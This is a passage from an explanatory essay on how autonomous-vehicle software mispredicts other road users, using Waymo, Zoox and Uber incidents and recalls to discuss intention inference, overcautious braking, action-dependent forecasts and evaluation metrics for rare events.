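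Here the software relied on its estimate for the part of the other vehicle it couldn't detect, even though the part it could detect was braking. Inferring the driver's intention might have made this error worse, because a driver who has just pulled out presumably means to join the traffic. The software needed to give more weight to the visible braking, whatever the reason for it.

The next case involves a towed vehicle, whose motion depended on the tow truck driver's intentions. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

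Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. It doesn't state what motion the software predicted, but the prediction was probably based on a towed vehicle following in line behind the one towing it. Inferring the tow-truck driver's goal would have helped only if the software could also predict how the pickup would follow. A missing case is also dangerous because every car with the same software can make the same mistake, as the second collision shows.

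### Misread intentions

Two recalls in 2025 involved intentions more directly. In April, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox collided with a car in Las Vegas. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the other car would continue forward, but that car stopped to yield. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" when the robotaxi was travelling faster than 40 mph (64 km/h) and a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped.

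The software apparently assumed that a driver who is edging out will keep going. People also edge out to get a better view or to check whether someone will let them in. Software that was better at inferring intentions could have considered these possibilities as well and favoured a path that was safe whether the driver went or stopped.

The other recall concerned school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted "the intended behavior of other agents". After that, the software classified some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on while the bus's signals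 were still active. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The car would have avoided some of these errors if it had recognised that the bus driver meant to stay stopped. The recall instead made remaining stopped for the bus a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. This is safer because the car no longer has to be right about what the bus driver intends.

Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the update. These incidents are not necessarily prediction errors. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January 2026 case in which the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant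 wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on.

### Expecting too much danger

A car that braked for every remote possibility would hardly move, and sudden braking is itself dangerous. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two Zoox test cars within four days. According to Zoox, the first car braked harder than necessary for a cyclist alongside it while the motorcyclist was apparently trying to overtake. In the second crash, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly and crossed behind the car from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

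*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, concludes that hard braking by Zoox's software contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox's preliminary view was that the problem was not a defect, because such situations were rare and the crashes were not severe, but it issued a recall.

The expected-cost calculation should include this danger. If braking hard has a 0.2% chance of causing a collision that also costs 1,000 points, stopping costs 1 + 2 = 3 points, and the threshold for stopping rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The car can also ease off instead. Suppose this costs 0.1 points and halves the chance of the original collision, without endangering anyone behind. Easing off is then better than driving on if the chance of a collision when driving on is above 0.02%, well below the 0.3% threshold for a hard stop.

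Fear of false alarms also contributed to the Tempe crash. Uber worried that its car would make extreme manoeuvres for hazards that did not exist, so when the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay ended only 0.2 seconds before impact.

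### How the car changes what it predicts

People respond to what the ego vehicle does, but the calculations so far have used the same forecast for every action it might take. A planner therefore needs the probability of each response given each action, written p(response | action).

Suppose the ego vehicle needs a gap in a dense queue. The next driver leaves one 5% of the time if the car stays in the middle of its lane, and 40% of the time if it signals and drifts towards the lane marking. If the car uses a fixed forecast of 5%, it predicts no benefit from drifting over, so it waits. Drivers then keep closing the gap, and the forecast appears accurate only because the car never tests it by signalling and drifting over.

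The opposite mistake is to assume that others will always make room. If the ego vehicle moves over because drivers usually brake for it, a driver who hasn't noticed it could hit it. A driver's response depends on what they expect the ego vehicle to do, which is the subject of second-order theory of mind. By drifting over slowly, the ego vehicle can check whether the driver is responding while it can still move back.

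Recorded traffic is of limited use for estimating these probabilities, because it shows how people responded to the recorded drivers' actions. The speed shortcut in pedestrian models is an extreme case of relying on someone else's decisions, since it works partly because a human driver has already braked.

### Testing for rare behaviour

Average displacement error can hide all these failures. Suppose a pedestrian steps out unexpectedly in one of 1,000 scenes, and this is the only scene in which someone could die. Predictor A has an error of 0.50 metres in every scene. Predictor B has an error of 5 metres in the scene with the pedestrian and 0.49 metres in the other 999. B still ranks above A, because its average error is about 0.495 metres.

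The measure also does not account for where an error occurs. A forecast that a person walking at 1.4 m/s will stand still is wrong by 2.8 metres after two seconds. This may be harmless on a wide pavement, but in Tempe an error of that size could be the difference between a person being in the next lane and being in the car's own.

Some probability scores penalise a missing explanation only slightly more than an unlikely one. If a pedestrian crosses after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98, and after a forecast of zero it is 1.00. The logarithmic score, −log p, is 4.6 for the forecast of 1% and infinite for the forecast of zero. It is better for penalising missing explanations, because a planner with a threshold of 0.1% would act on the forecast of 1% and ignore the forecast of zero.

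One direct test is to report results for rare cases separately, as Rasouli and Kotseruba did for crossings in front of faster cars, but it is hard to find enough of these cases. If a predictor fails in one encounter in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Ordinary driving may not include the right encounters, even over many trips. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash.

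Researchers can also change ordinary scenes, as Albrecht and colleagues did by making a slowing car suddenly accelerate. Companies also monitor their fleets. Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus error this way, but only after their cars had begun passing stopped buses more often on public roads.

A third approach is to start from a known crash and vary it. Volvo built the car in the Tempe crash, but its emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. To test that braking, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. The braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so it did not test how the braking would perform with the repeated changes of classification that had caused Uber's software to err.
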